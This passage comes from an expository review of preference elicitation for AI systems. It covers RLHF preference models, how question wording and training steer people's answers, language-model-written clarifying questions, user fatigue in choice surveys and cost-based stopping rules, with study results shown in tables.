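The first row is the partial return, the sum of the rewards within the path. Most RLHF methods assume that people prefer the path with the higher partial return, which here is the coin path. The last row is the regret, the number of points lost through poor decisions. A model based on regret predicts that people prefer the goal path. With the softmax and β = 1, the partial return model gives the coin path a 73% chance of being preferred, while the regret model gives the goal path a 99% chance.

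Using the wrong model of how people choose can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose someone picks the goal path because it leads to the goal, but the system assumes that they compared partial returns. Both paths have three moves, so their partial returns differ only by the coin on the other path, and the system will infer that the person dislikes coins.

Earlier research by some of the same group had found that regret describes people's answers better than partial return does. But partial return is simpler to compute and more existing research builds on it, so a designer may prefer answers that follow it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to push answers towards each model in turn. They first taught all participants what everything on the map was worth, so that they could compare the reward function the system learned with the correct one.

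**Displaying return or regret.** The first experiment tested only whether people will follow a preference model when doing so is easy. In it, 39 people saw each path's partial return, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Everyone judged between 35 and 50 pairs of paths by answering the question "Which shows better behavior?" The researchers did not tell anyone to use the displayed numbers. This method can't work in practice, because computing the numbers requires the reward function that the system is trying to learn.

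**Training.** In the second experiment, each condition had 10 participants, who each judged 50 pairs. One training group learned to calculate the partial return, called the "score so far", and the other learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which ranks the paths by regret. Both groups then practised on sample pairs and received feedback. A follow-up gave new participants the same training but tested them on a different task with different rewards, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth.

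**Changing only the question.** In the third experiment, nine people per condition received no special training and saw one of three questions:

- Control: "Which path do you prefer?"
- Partial return: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- Regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's answers matched the model that the researchers were aiming for.

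| Method | Target model | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same task | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same task | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
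| Question only | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the numbers and training them on the same task worked for both models. Changing the question worked only for partial return, and training for regret did not carry over to the new task. All the other differences in the table were statistically significant. But the tests counted individual answers, and with only nine or ten people per group, two or three unusual participants could produce much of a 10-point difference.

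The samples were also selective, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded people who failed a comprehension test or preferred a path that ended in the worst possible outcome. This removed 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment, larger shares than a commercial service could realistically exclude.

The trained groups had to say which path had the highest "score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score", while the control group said which path they preferred. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the different question, which asked for a calculation rather than a preference.

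### Why training for regret did not carry over

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second set of rules tired people out, but the difficulty of the calculation seems a better explanation. To calculate a path's partial return, a person only has to add up the points on the screen, but regret also requires finding the best route from wherever the path ends. On a seven-point scale, participants trained for regret rated their ability to work out the quantity at 4.6, compared with 6.0 for those trained for partial return. They also found it harder to stay focused, but rated the difficulty at only 2.4 on average, where 1 is "very easy" and 7 is "very difficult".

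Training also had less room to improve the answers, because 73% of untrained answers on the new task already matched regret. People seem to judge by something like regret when they just look at two paths, and making them calculate it may replace a good intuition with unreliable arithmetic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training the intuition instead.

### Closer answers and better rewards

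Because the goal is to learn the right reward function, the researchers also checked how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving. Influencing people improved the results in most conditions, including regret training on the new task and the regret question, even though neither had made the answers fit the model significantly better. These comparisons come from reading curves, not from statistical tests, so chance may explain some of the improvement.

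The clearest failure was training for partial return on the original task. People followed the model more closely, but the system learned worse rewards than from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of partial return. When both paths have three moves, adding the same number of points to every move leaves the difference between the paths' totals unchanged, so the system can't learn from those answers whether driving loses or earns points. If driving earned enough points, the best plan would be never to arrive. Only pairs in which one path ends early can distinguish these cases, and just 72 of the 500 pairs did so.

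A final experiment added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit, so a good decision could turn out badly. This separates regret from a third model, the change in expected return, which also counts luck. Under the third model, winning the lottery is better than losing it, whereas regret counts only the mistake of buying the ticket. To steer people towards the third model, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The answers moved significantly towards regret instead, with no significant move towards the third model. Wording is easy to change, but its effects are hard to predict, so a designer has to test each new question on people.

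### Answers meant to train an AI

People may also adjust their answers without any prompting if they know what the answers are for. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

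In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers, half of which supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 of them that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected significantly more of the unfair offers (those that gave them $3 or less) than the control group did. The two groups treated fair offers alike.

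These participants might have been hoping for better offers later. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore told some people that only others would face the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups rejected more of them than the control group, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation. However, rejecting an unfair offer cost participants at most 15 cents, because they received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round.

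In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), the same researchers extended the work to five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. They invited people back to play again and told them their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still behaved differently, which the researchers interpret as a habit. Three further experiments, in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), suggest that people reject unfair offers by intuition when training an AI. Participants could have earned more by teaching the AI to accept such offers, but tended not to.

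The effect may be weaker when fairness is not at stake. A renter choosing a flat for themselves has little reason to set a good example for the website. The effect matters more for systems like the one that allocates donor hearts, where the answers help set policy for other people. There the adjusted answers may even be more useful, since the designers want to know what rule people would endorse. A system that must predict what people will do needs the unadjusted answers. Hiding the purpose of the questions would be dishonest, so a designer should at least say whether people are answering for themselves or proposing a rule for everyone.

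### Does steering distort the preference?

One objection to the approach of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues is that if people learn to answer as the model assumes, a good fit no longer shows that the model describes what they want. The researchers reply that they change only how people turn their reward function into an answer, not the reward function itself.

This is a reasonable defence for the driving task. With "Which path do you prefer?", it is unclear whether people should count only the moves on the screen or also what could happen next. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" makes it clear that only the moves on the screen count, without changing what a coin is worth. The system can then interpret the answers based on what people were comparing. The learned rewards also usually improved, which counts against the idea that steering merely produced answers that fit the model.

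But the reward function stayed the same largely because the researchers had assigned it, telling participants, for example, that a coin was worth 1 point. A renter has no such list of values, and if they form their preferences while answering, the question may affect what they prefer. A renter asked which flat "reflects better decision-making" might start to think about what their parents would say. The habits that Treiman and colleagues found also suggest that answering in a particular way can change how people behave afterwards.

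Even in the driving task, people could follow a model without agreeing with it. After training on the original task, people who had learned to use the "score so far" agreed only about half the time that the path with the higher score was better. Their average rating was 4.2 on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), compared with 6.3 for people who had learned to use regret. An algorithm can use the score group's answers if it treats them as comparisons of points, but they would mislead anyone who took them as a record of which path people wanted.

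On a letting site, where nobody knows the correct weights, a designer can test whether steering distorts the answers by including a few ordinary, unsteered questions. If steering only makes the renter's answers clearer, weights learned from steered questions should predict the ordinary choices better than weights learned from the same number of ordinary questions. If the weights from steered questions predict steered answers well but ordinary choices badly, the renter has learned to answer the site's questions in a way that doesn't show which flat they would take.

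## Open-ended questions written by language models

In almost all the systems described so far, a designer decides in advance which features the questions can cover. If a letting site's list of features leaves out pets, the site can never ask a renter about their dog. A language model doesn't need such a list, because it can ask the renter what they are looking for and base its next questions on the answer. If the answer mentions a dog, it can ask how big the dog is and whether it needs a garden.

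### From transcript to prediction

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. One language model both asks the questions and makes the predictions:

1. The model receives a description of the task and all the questions and answers so far, with an instruction to write the most informative next question.
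2. The person answers in their own words, at whatever length they like.
3. At the end, the model receives the whole transcript and a new case, such as an unfamiliar article. It outputs the probability that the person would say yes to it.

The instruction in step 1 can specify any of three kinds of question. The model can invent an example for the person to judge, such as an article with a headline and a short description. It can also ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person enjoys reading about health, or an open question, such as which hobbies they enjoy and why.

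This method needs neither a feature list nor a formula that turns features into a score. A renter can say that they would live further out if there were a tram. They can also give their reasons, which the system would have to infer from an A-or-B choice.

The main thing lost is an explicit belief about the person's preferences. The model is instructed to ask the most informative question, but nothing calculates how informative any question would be. The system therefore can't stop when the expected gain falls below a set threshold, and it has no stated rule for weighing two contradictory answers. The model may handle both problems sensibly, but a designer can't inspect how.

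The designer also loses control over wording. Two renters who want the same thing may get differently worded questions, and the previous section showed that wording can change the answer. Survey researchers have spent decades learning how design choices affect standardised questionnaires. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) lists the number and phrasing of follow-up questions, and the influence of an artificial interviewer, among the open questions about interviews conducted by AI.

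### Articles, stolen bread and email addresses

Li and colleagues used GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, to test GATE on 388 people. They chose three subjects on which people differ: which online articles someone would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Each participant used one method for up to five minutes and then judged a set of new cases. Each combination of method and subject had 19 to 31 participants.

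For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences instead of answering questions. For articles, two more groups labelled real examples, chosen either at random or to cover a variety of topics.

The researchers scored each prediction by the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If it put the chance of a "yes" at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. They tracked how this score rose minute by minute, so a method earned credit for learning quickly. (The clock left out the time GPT-4 took to respond, which a later section takes up.)

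All three kinds of question significantly improved predictions about articles and bread compared with asking nothing, but only the invented examples did so for email addresses. Yes-or-no questions did better than the written paragraphs on all three subjects, although the difference for bread was not significant. GATE did better in 7 of the 10 comparisons with written paragraphs. Open questions about articles did significantly better than both ways of labelling real examples.

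Participants also rated how mentally demanding their method was, from 1 to 7. They generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to judge an example or say yes or no.

For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. The difference may be noise, but some people's rules did contradict their later choices. One participant wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" and then accepted user@domain.edu. They had probably written down the endings that came to mind and recognised .edu only when they saw it. An invented example ending in .edu would have revealed the omission during the session.

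Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to the model had changed people's preferences. For each test question, they compared the share of people who said yes after GATE with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph, and saw no sign of a shift. But the check could have missed one. With about 30 people in one group and 90 in the other, chance alone can produce a difference of 20 percentage points on a single question. Shifts in opposite directions would also cancel out.

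By contrast, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a more recent experiment with 200 people, reports that conversations with language models temporarily moved people's value priorities towards a personal focus. The models in those conversations gave advice about dilemmas, which may influence people more than a question does.

### Putting the uncertainty back

Li and colleagues suggested combining generated questions with an explicit measure of uncertainty. Handa and colleagues did this in the news recommender from the first section. GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. A Bayesian model turns the ranking into a prior that allows people to differ more on the higher-ranked features. The model then selects the A-or-B question with the highest expected information gain. Each option combines two of the ten features,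 which makes 990 possible questions. GPT-4 words the selected question and adds examples.

Around 40 people tried each version for five minutes and then chose one *New York Times* article from each of 15 pairs. The Bayesian model predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did from a transcript of the same questions and answers. The Bayesian model also learned more from the selected questions than from A-or-B questions chosen by GPT-4.

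However, when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open questions worked far better than either kind of A-or-B question. The full Bayesian system still did better than this combination, but it could not use open answers. The study therefore does not show how well a system would do if it kept an explicit belief and updated it from people's answers in their own words.

When GPT-4 asked open questions, one participant complained that it kept asking the same question, and another that it ignored much of their input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". People's own rankings of the ten features poorly predicted which articles they chose. As with the email problem, people's descriptions of their preferences can be less accurate than a model of their choices.

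Newer methods extend the calculation to questions that a language model writes. In *Value of Information* (2026), the model lists what the person might want and gives each possibility a probability. It also predicts how the person would answer a question in each case, which is enough to calculate the question's value. The method allows only closed questions, because the calculation needs a finite list of answers.

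Suppose a renter asks for somewhere quiet. The model might put a 50% probability on traffic as the renter's main worry, 30% on neighbours and 20% on nearby bars. If the renter answers without error, asking whether traffic is the main worry yields 1 bit of information on average, and asking about bars yields 0.72 bits. These figures are accurate only if the model's probabilities are. If traffic is actually the main worry for 90% of such renters, the first question yields 0.47 bits.

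The amounts that language models give on a person's behalf may be inconsistent. Someone who would pay 900 euros for one flat and 820 for another should be indifferent between the first flat and the second plus 80 euros. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) applied tests of this kind to such amounts in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the answers. A system that infers preferences from a language model may therefore get different results depending on how it asks.

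Evidence from real users is also thin. *BED-LLM* (2025) selects model-written questions by expected information gain and recommended better films than a model that was simply told to ask good questions. But a language model playing 200 invented film fans gave the answers. (A later section discusses such stand-ins.)

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested explicit weights on people, but their system did not actively select its questions. A language model first found ten dimensions that might explain people's choices, such as the emotional depth of a film. Participants then made 20 choices. After each one, some saw and could correct three sentences about what the system had inferred. One group could only keep or remove each sentence, while another could move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

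| Change in accuracy on other choices, in percentage points | Moral dilemmas (450 people) | Films (449 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dimensions from the language model instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding corrections: keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Adding corrections: five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. In the film group that could keep or remove sentences, the corrections did not help. Participants in that group still clearly preferred the profile that included their corrections and rated its predictions more accurate. If a letting site asked a renter whether its summary of their tastes was right, a "yes" would be weak evidence that the site could predict which flat they would take.

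### Measuring how vague a request is

AttriFy, the system in *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026), uses a different kind of uncertainty to decide when to ask. It helps people turn a vague quality of an essay, such as originality, into something a program can measure. It estimates the "softness" of a description, or how many valid interpretations the description allows.

A language model writes ten ways to measure the quality, and a formula calculates how many of them are effectively distinct. The result is 1 if all ten mean the same thing and 10 if they have nothing in common. It would be 2 if they formed two unrelated groups of five identical measures. The system rescales the result to a score from 0 to 100. If the score is 65 or more, the system asks a clarifying question. If it is between 30 and 65, the system proposes a measure and then asks a question. If it is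 30 or below, the system proposes a measure and invites the user to suggest something else.

The score agreed fairly well with human judgment. In a preliminary study with 62 people, it had a correlation of 0.74 with average ratings of softness across 50 descriptions. A within-subject study tested whether knowing when to ask improves the conversation. In it, 32 people spent 15 minutes with AttriFy and 15 minutes with an ordinary language model chat that proposed measures at every step.

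The two systems did not differ significantly in any of people's ratings or in workload. Twelve people would choose AttriFy for a similar task, 16 would choose the ordinary chat, and four had no preference. The order in which people used the systems seems to have mattered more, since 20 of the 28 with a preference picked the system they had used second. AttriFy proposed fewer measures (8.8 on average, compared with 11.2), and the ones people accepted overlapped less.

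Asking for clarification often failed to make a description less soft. Between consecutive answers on the same topic, the softness score rose 46% of the time and fell 48% of the time. One participant first asked for strong reasoning, then specified empirical evidence, credible sources and the integration of findings. The score rose from 39 to 62, even though the added detail gave the system much more information about what this person wanted.

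This is probably because the score counts ways to measure a description, and a detailed wish can be harder to measure than a simple one. When a renter explains that they mind traffic at night but not children during the day, there is less uncertainty about their preferences, but the site has two things to measure instead of one. Deciding whether to keep asking questions requires an estimate of the uncertainty about preferences. Some wishes may also be hard to define. After being asked repeatedly what makes an essay good, one participant wrote, "I felt like I was coming up against its fundamental absence of taste."

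### People check less after answering questions

Even a well-chosen clarifying question can have a side effect. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) studied what people do with the recommendation that follows. They randomly assigned 180 people to an assistant that asked two clarifying questions before answering or to one that answered immediately.

Each participant worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, a car or a smart lock. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The clarifying questions were only about preferences and covered two of the three parts.

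The researchers assembled the assistant's replies from paragraphs they had prepared. One of the three replies met every requirement, and the other two each broke one, for example by recommending a self-install lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the error by comparing the reply with them. Each participant then either accepted the reply unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed.

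| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the reply | 81 s | 55 s |
| Replies accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Ratings of general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, so people seem to have concluded that the assistant could handle this particular task, not that it was more reliable overall.

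Some of the extra acceptance is a benefit, because replies that followed people's stated preferences gave them less to object to. The share of replies that drew a request based on personal preference fell from 19% to 11%. But the questions did little to help people tell good replies from bad ones. Without questions, people accepted correct replies 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones, and with questions the gap was 24 points. In this experiment, two out of three replies were faulty in both groups, though checking less would be reasonable if the questions had made errors rarer.

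Zheng and colleagues also varied where the error was. For people who answered questions, half the faulty replies had the error in a part that a question had covered, and half had it elsewhere. The first kind still followed the stated preference, as with the self-installed lock that arrives too late. Participants accepted 60% of these replies, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. When they asked for changes, they named the error in 23% of cases, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere.

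The group without questions accepted 39% of faulty replies, so most of the increase came from errors close to a question. On the letting site, the assistant might ask whether a renter would rather have a balcony or a larger kitchen, then recommend a flat with a balcony whose rent is above their limit. The renter can see from the balcony that the assistant used their answer, and may not check the rent.

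Two explanations fit this result. Answering a question may make a topic feel settled, as it does when two people check that they have understood each other. Or people may be less critical of a paragraph because it gives them what they wanted. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because the paragraph written after each question always followed the person's answer, while the paragraph on the remaining part followed a randomly chosen preference. Adding a third group who state the same preferences in their first message, without being asked, could help. If they checked as little as the group that answered questions, the content of the reply would be the more likely cause.

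Familiarity may also explain some of the time saved, since people who had already thought about two parts of a decision could read about them faster. But familiarity does not easily explain why they accepted more errors in those parts. Nobody had to live with the lock or pay the rent, and people may check more carefully when a decision affects them.

The researchers suggest that assistants run extra checks on the topics they have asked about, or prompt users to compare the reply with their requirements. They tested neither remedy. For a fixed limit such as a maximum rent, a letting site can use an ordinary program to reject any flat that exceeds it, which avoids relying on the renter's attention.

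### When people would rather have an answer

Sometimes people do not want a question at all. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people messages from real conversations with chatbots, each with three possible replies: a direct answer, a practical question (for instance, about the task), and a question that encouraged the user to explore the topic or examine their assumptions. Across 230 items, participants most often preferred the direct answer and found it the most natural. But they more often picked the exploratory question as the reply that would make them want to keep thinking.

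This comparison puts questions at a disadvantage because participants never saw the better answer a question might have led to. They were also judging messages other people had written, so they may not have cared about the result. The differences between situations are more useful. People were more open to questions when the message asked for advice or concerned creative work or research, and less open when it asked for an explanation. This fits the purpose of eliciting preferences, since the best flat depends on who is asking, while an explanation of how a deposit works mostly does not.

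The best kind of question may also change during a conversation. In a preliminary study reported in *When and How to Ask* (2026), people choosing between possible replies favoured questions about general attributes at first and questions about specific items later. A letting assistant could start with an open question about what matters to the renter, then offer pairs of real flats once it has a rough idea.

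An assistant can answer first and include its questions in the answer, but people may overlook them. In one part of *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), the assistant gave long answers with clarifying questions in the middle or at the end, and only 1 of 10 participants answered the questions directly. The others said they had not always noticed the questions or had not thought them essential. In an earlier part of the study, where participants more often read the whole reply, all or nearly all of them answered the questions.

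## Fatigue and the number of questions

People may answer a system's questions worse as a session goes on, or better. Tiredness makes it harder to compare options carefully, and boredom makes people stop trying even when they still could. Learning improves their answers. *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments* (Campbell, Boeri and colleagues, 2015) describes two kinds of learning: people get used to how the questions work, and they discover what they want. If a renter's tenth answer is as reliable as their first, they may not have tired, or practice may have made up for their fatigue.

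### Telling tiredness, boredom and learning apart

Survey researchers usually look at how the amount of error changes with a question's position. They give each position t its own multiplier α in the choice model:

utility in question t = α_t × (weighted sum of the features) + random error

The multiplier works like the consistency parameter β. Researchers fix it at 1 for the first question and estimate it for later questions. A renter who picks the better of flats A and B 80% of the time when the multiplier is 1 would do so 75% of the time if it fell to 0.8 and 84% of the time if it rose to 1.2. A rising multiplier suggests learning, and a falling one suggests tiredness or boredom. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) point out in *Not bored yet* that researchers cannot tell tiredness from boredom using choices alone.

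Trap questions have a known right answer, so a wrong answer reveals carelessness. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) mixed ten of them into 40 ordinary questions and excluded people who failed. The letting site could use flats C and D, since C is better on both features. But a bored renter who reads only the rents would pass that test. The site needs two flats with the same rent and very different locations to catch that renter.

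A renter may answer faster because they have learned the layout or because they have stopped reading. If they still pass the trap questions, learning is the more likely explanation.

The NASA-TLX workload questionnaire has no item for boredom. People usually fill it in at the end, so it can't show when the questions became a burden.

### What long surveys found

Hess and colleagues examined five surveys in which people chose between hypothetical journeys that differed in features such as time and cost. Each person answered 8 to 16 questions in random order. The table gives the multiplier for the last question in four of the surveys.

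| Survey | People | Questions | Last multiplier | Significantly different from 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, group 1 | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 | No |
| Atlanta toll road, group 2 | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 | Yes |
| Atlanta toll road, group 3 | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 | Yes |
| British rail travel | 397 | 15 | 1.61 | No |
| Danish commuters | 472 | 8 | 1.21 | No |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | 8 | 0.61 | Yes |
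| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 | No |
| Sydney non-commuters | 205 | 16 | 1.09 | No |

In the fifth survey, 304 Australian commuters answered 16 questions, again with some signs of learning and none of fatigue.

The Danish non-commuters are only an apparent exception, because their multiplier fell sharply between the first and second questions, too early for fatigue to be the cause. On the first question, many of them picked the option on the left. This made their choices easy to predict, so the model estimated little error, even though travel time had no significant effect on what they chose. Low error can therefore occur when people take a shortcut instead of thinking carefully.

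This matters for active systems because the first answer influences every later question. A site could begin with a fixed practice question and ignore the answer when estimating the weights and choosing the next question.

Adjusting for the changes in error made almost no difference to the estimated value of people's time. In the first Atlanta group, the estimate was $11.45 an hour without the adjustment and $11.44 with it. But the weights sometimes drifted. In two of the Atlanta groups, people cared more about tolls later in the survey.

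Hess and colleagues review earlier research, which had produced mixed results. Two studies found learning over the first six or nine questions and fatigue after that. Another randomly varied the length of the survey and found that, compared with five questions, error was lower with nine but slightly higher with 17. A comparison of online and postal surveys found that answers got worse during the online survey but not during the postal one.

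Worries about fatigue often go back to a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, in which error rose significantly over a survey of up to 16 choices. Hess and colleagues suggest that the study's design was partly responsible. Each person compared random pairs from a set of nine options until the researchers could infer a complete ranking, so the same options may have come up repeatedly.

### People who change and people who don't

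An average over hundreds of people can hide a minority who tire. Campbell and colleagues looked for such a minority among 624 people interviewed in the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland. Each person chose 16 times between schemes to save rare fish in a lake from extinction, without knowing in advance how many choices there would be.

In a model that treated everyone alike, the multiplier was 12% lower in the last four questions than in the four before. In a model that allowed for different types of people, about two-thirds kept the same weights and level of error throughout. Nearly all the others changed twice, after the first eight questions and again before the last four.

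Campbell and colleagues interpret these changes as learning followed by fatigue, but their model counts any difference between the early and middle questions as learning, and any difference between the middle and late questions as fatigue, whatever its direction.

The estimates suggest that the roughly one person in six whose weights changed gave cost dozens of times as much weight in the early and late questions as in the middle ones. In the late questions, saving more species no longer made these people more likely to choose a scheme. They seem to have started with a simple rule, roughly "pick the cheaper one", considered the fish for a while, and then gone back to the rule. Answers that follow a simple rule can be very consistent, so a system that checks only for rising error would miss the change.

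### Why active sessions may be more tiring

These surveys suggest that most people can answer 10 or 15 questions without their answers getting noticeably worse. For several reasons, this may not apply to active queries.

In the surveys that Hess and colleagues analysed, the questions came in random order, so late questions were no harder on average than early ones. An active system tends to move towards close calls, which may make its later questions more tiring. But people contradict themselves more often on close calls even when they are fresh, so a rise in contradictions would not prove that the later questions are more tiring. To separate fatigue from difficulty, a site could ask a few randomly drawn questions at the start, middle and end of the session, and compare the errors on those.

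Bradley and Daly's survey, which did find fatigue, resembles an active session in some ways. It showed participants the same options repeatedly, as a system with a small pool of good options will. As participants filled in their rankings, the pairs whose order was still unknown were increasingly neighbours in the ranking, which are the hardest to choose between.

Survey researchers also mostly want averages, so it matters little to them if a sixth of participants stop thinking near the end, but a letting site has to work out each renter's preferences accurately from perhaps ten answers. An analysis of errors in late answers also leaves out the renters who close the page before giving any.

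Even moderate fatigue can make questions much less useful. The comparison between flats A and B provides 0.28 bits when β = 1. If tiredness halves β, the renter picks the better flat only 67% of the time and the question provides 0.08 bits. The site would need more than three answers from a tired renter to learn as much as from one answer when the renter is rested. If it assumes β is unchanged, it will keep counting each answer as 0.28 bits.

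### Comparisons that took 44 seconds and 19 seconds

For some people, even a short session is hard work. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, caused by conditions such as stroke or spinal cord injury. They watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and expressed their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them. Everyone tried three methods, in varying order:

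| Method | Average time | Finished? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: choose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s | Yes |
| Spoken or written feedback in their own words | 6 min 16 s | Yes |
| Comparisons: 153 pairs of settings | 30 min (time limit) | No, about 41 pairs |

All 153 comparisons would have taken almost two hours at 44 seconds each. Participants rated giving feedback as less of a burden than making comparisons on every part of the NASA-TLX. They also rated feedback as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, even though giving feedback took two minutes longer, so time alone is not a good measure of burden. One participant who had just finished the comparisons was so tired that giving feedback felt like hard work too.

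This is strong evidence against asking people with severe impairments to compare every pair, but the study did not test active selection. Shankar and colleagues argue that even actively chosen comparisons would be too many. At their pace, participants could have made eight comparisons in the time they spent giving feedback, and eight error-free answers can single out one of 256 combinations of settings. Real answers would narrow the choice less, but a fair test would compare feedback with about eight well-chosen questions.

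The researchers could not compare how well the methods captured people's preferences, because nobody finished the comparisons. However, participants approved of the robot behaviour that a language model derived from their feedback. One person gave four words of feedback and another gave 226, so this method seems to suit both people who want to say little and those who want to explain.

*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) reported that active comparisons went much more smoothly. Thirteen people compared pairs of game-controller vibrations that varied in intensity, rhythm and two other properties. The system chose each pair by expected information gain. Participants answered 40 questions in an average of 12 minutes and 43 seconds, or 19 seconds each, and could replay the vibrations as often as they liked. Their average workload score was 3.7 out of 20. Effort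 scored highest, at 7.7, and frustration lowest, at 1.6.

After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The system treated low-confidence answers as much noisier, so a "very unsure" choice hardly changed its estimate of the person's preferences. This offers some protection against fatigue, provided tired people notice they are guessing.

The learned preferences correctly predicted 92% of choices in a final test. But each person answered only four test questions, and in three of them one option was the vibration the system ranked highest for that person. The researchers designed these pairs to have a clear winner. A harder check used vibrations that participants had tuned by hand to be as pleasant as possible. On average, the system ranked these favourites above 81% of all possible vibrations, so it had learned roughly what people liked.

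The study shows that adults aged 18 to 43 can tolerate 40 active comparisons when each takes a few seconds to feel. It does not show that people needed 40 or that their last answers were as good as their first. Zhang and colleagues did not model fatigue, and they had no group that answered fewer questions.

### Charging for each question

When people label data, a system can pass the next item to someone less tired. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) tested this idea on simulated annotators whose mood and tiredness varied. Reassigning questions doesn't work for preferences, because nobody else can say what the renter wants. The site therefore has to decide when another question is no longer worth asking.

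As the first section explained, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each query's expected information gain and stop when no query is worth its cost. The cost can reflect how long a question takes, how hard it is to interpret or how many similar ones the person has already seen. Suppose the best available question is worth 0.28 bits at first, then 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, and every question costs 0.10:

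| Questions asked | Gain from the latest | Total gain | Total cost | Total gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The site asks three questions and stops, because the fourth would cost 0.02 bits more than it brings in.

It might seem that a fourth question could still pay off by preparing the ground for a very useful fifth. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this can't happen, using the following argument:

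1. The total information from a series of further questions is the gain from the first plus whatever each later question adds.
2. On average, a question adds no more after other answers than it would if the site asked it now, because the answers partly overlap.
3. If the site asked it now, no question would be worth its cost.
4. Every question in the series therefore loses on average, and so does the series as a whole.

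Conversely, if some question is worth its cost now, asking it is at least as good as stopping.

The second step holds for a series that the site fixes in advance, but an adaptive site can sometimes do better. Suppose the site is 90% sure that the renter is thrifty. Asking about flats A and B again is worth 0.105 bits and costs 0.11, so under the rule it should stop. But if it asked, there is a 26% chance that the renter would give the unexpected answer, leaving the site only 69% sure. Another such question would then be worth 0.24 bits, 0.13 more than its cost. Asking once, and a second time only after an unexpected answer, gains 0.03 bits on average after costs, so the rule stops slightly too early in this case. Looking two questions ahead before stopping would fix this but would take more computation.

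The proof also assumes that questions won't take less effort later, and learning can break this assumption. Suppose the renter's effort is 0.30 for the first question, because they have to learn how the comparisons work, and 0.05 for each later one. The site would never start, since the first question yields only 0.28 bits. Yet three questions would yield 0.60 bits for a total effort of 0.40. Fatigue is easier to handle because it makes later questions take more effort. If the effort rises from 0.10 to 0.13 to 0.16, the site stops after two questions, and waiting would only make further questions less worthwhile.

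It is harder to decide how many bits of information a question must be expected to yield to be worth asking. Bıyık and colleagues set this threshold by watching when simulated users' results stopped improving, then tested the stopping rule on 100 other simulated users. The rule ended their sessions close to the best point. But a threshold set this way reflects when learning levels off, not how much people mind another question. Their study with real people used a fixed number of questions, so the stopping rule remains untested on people.

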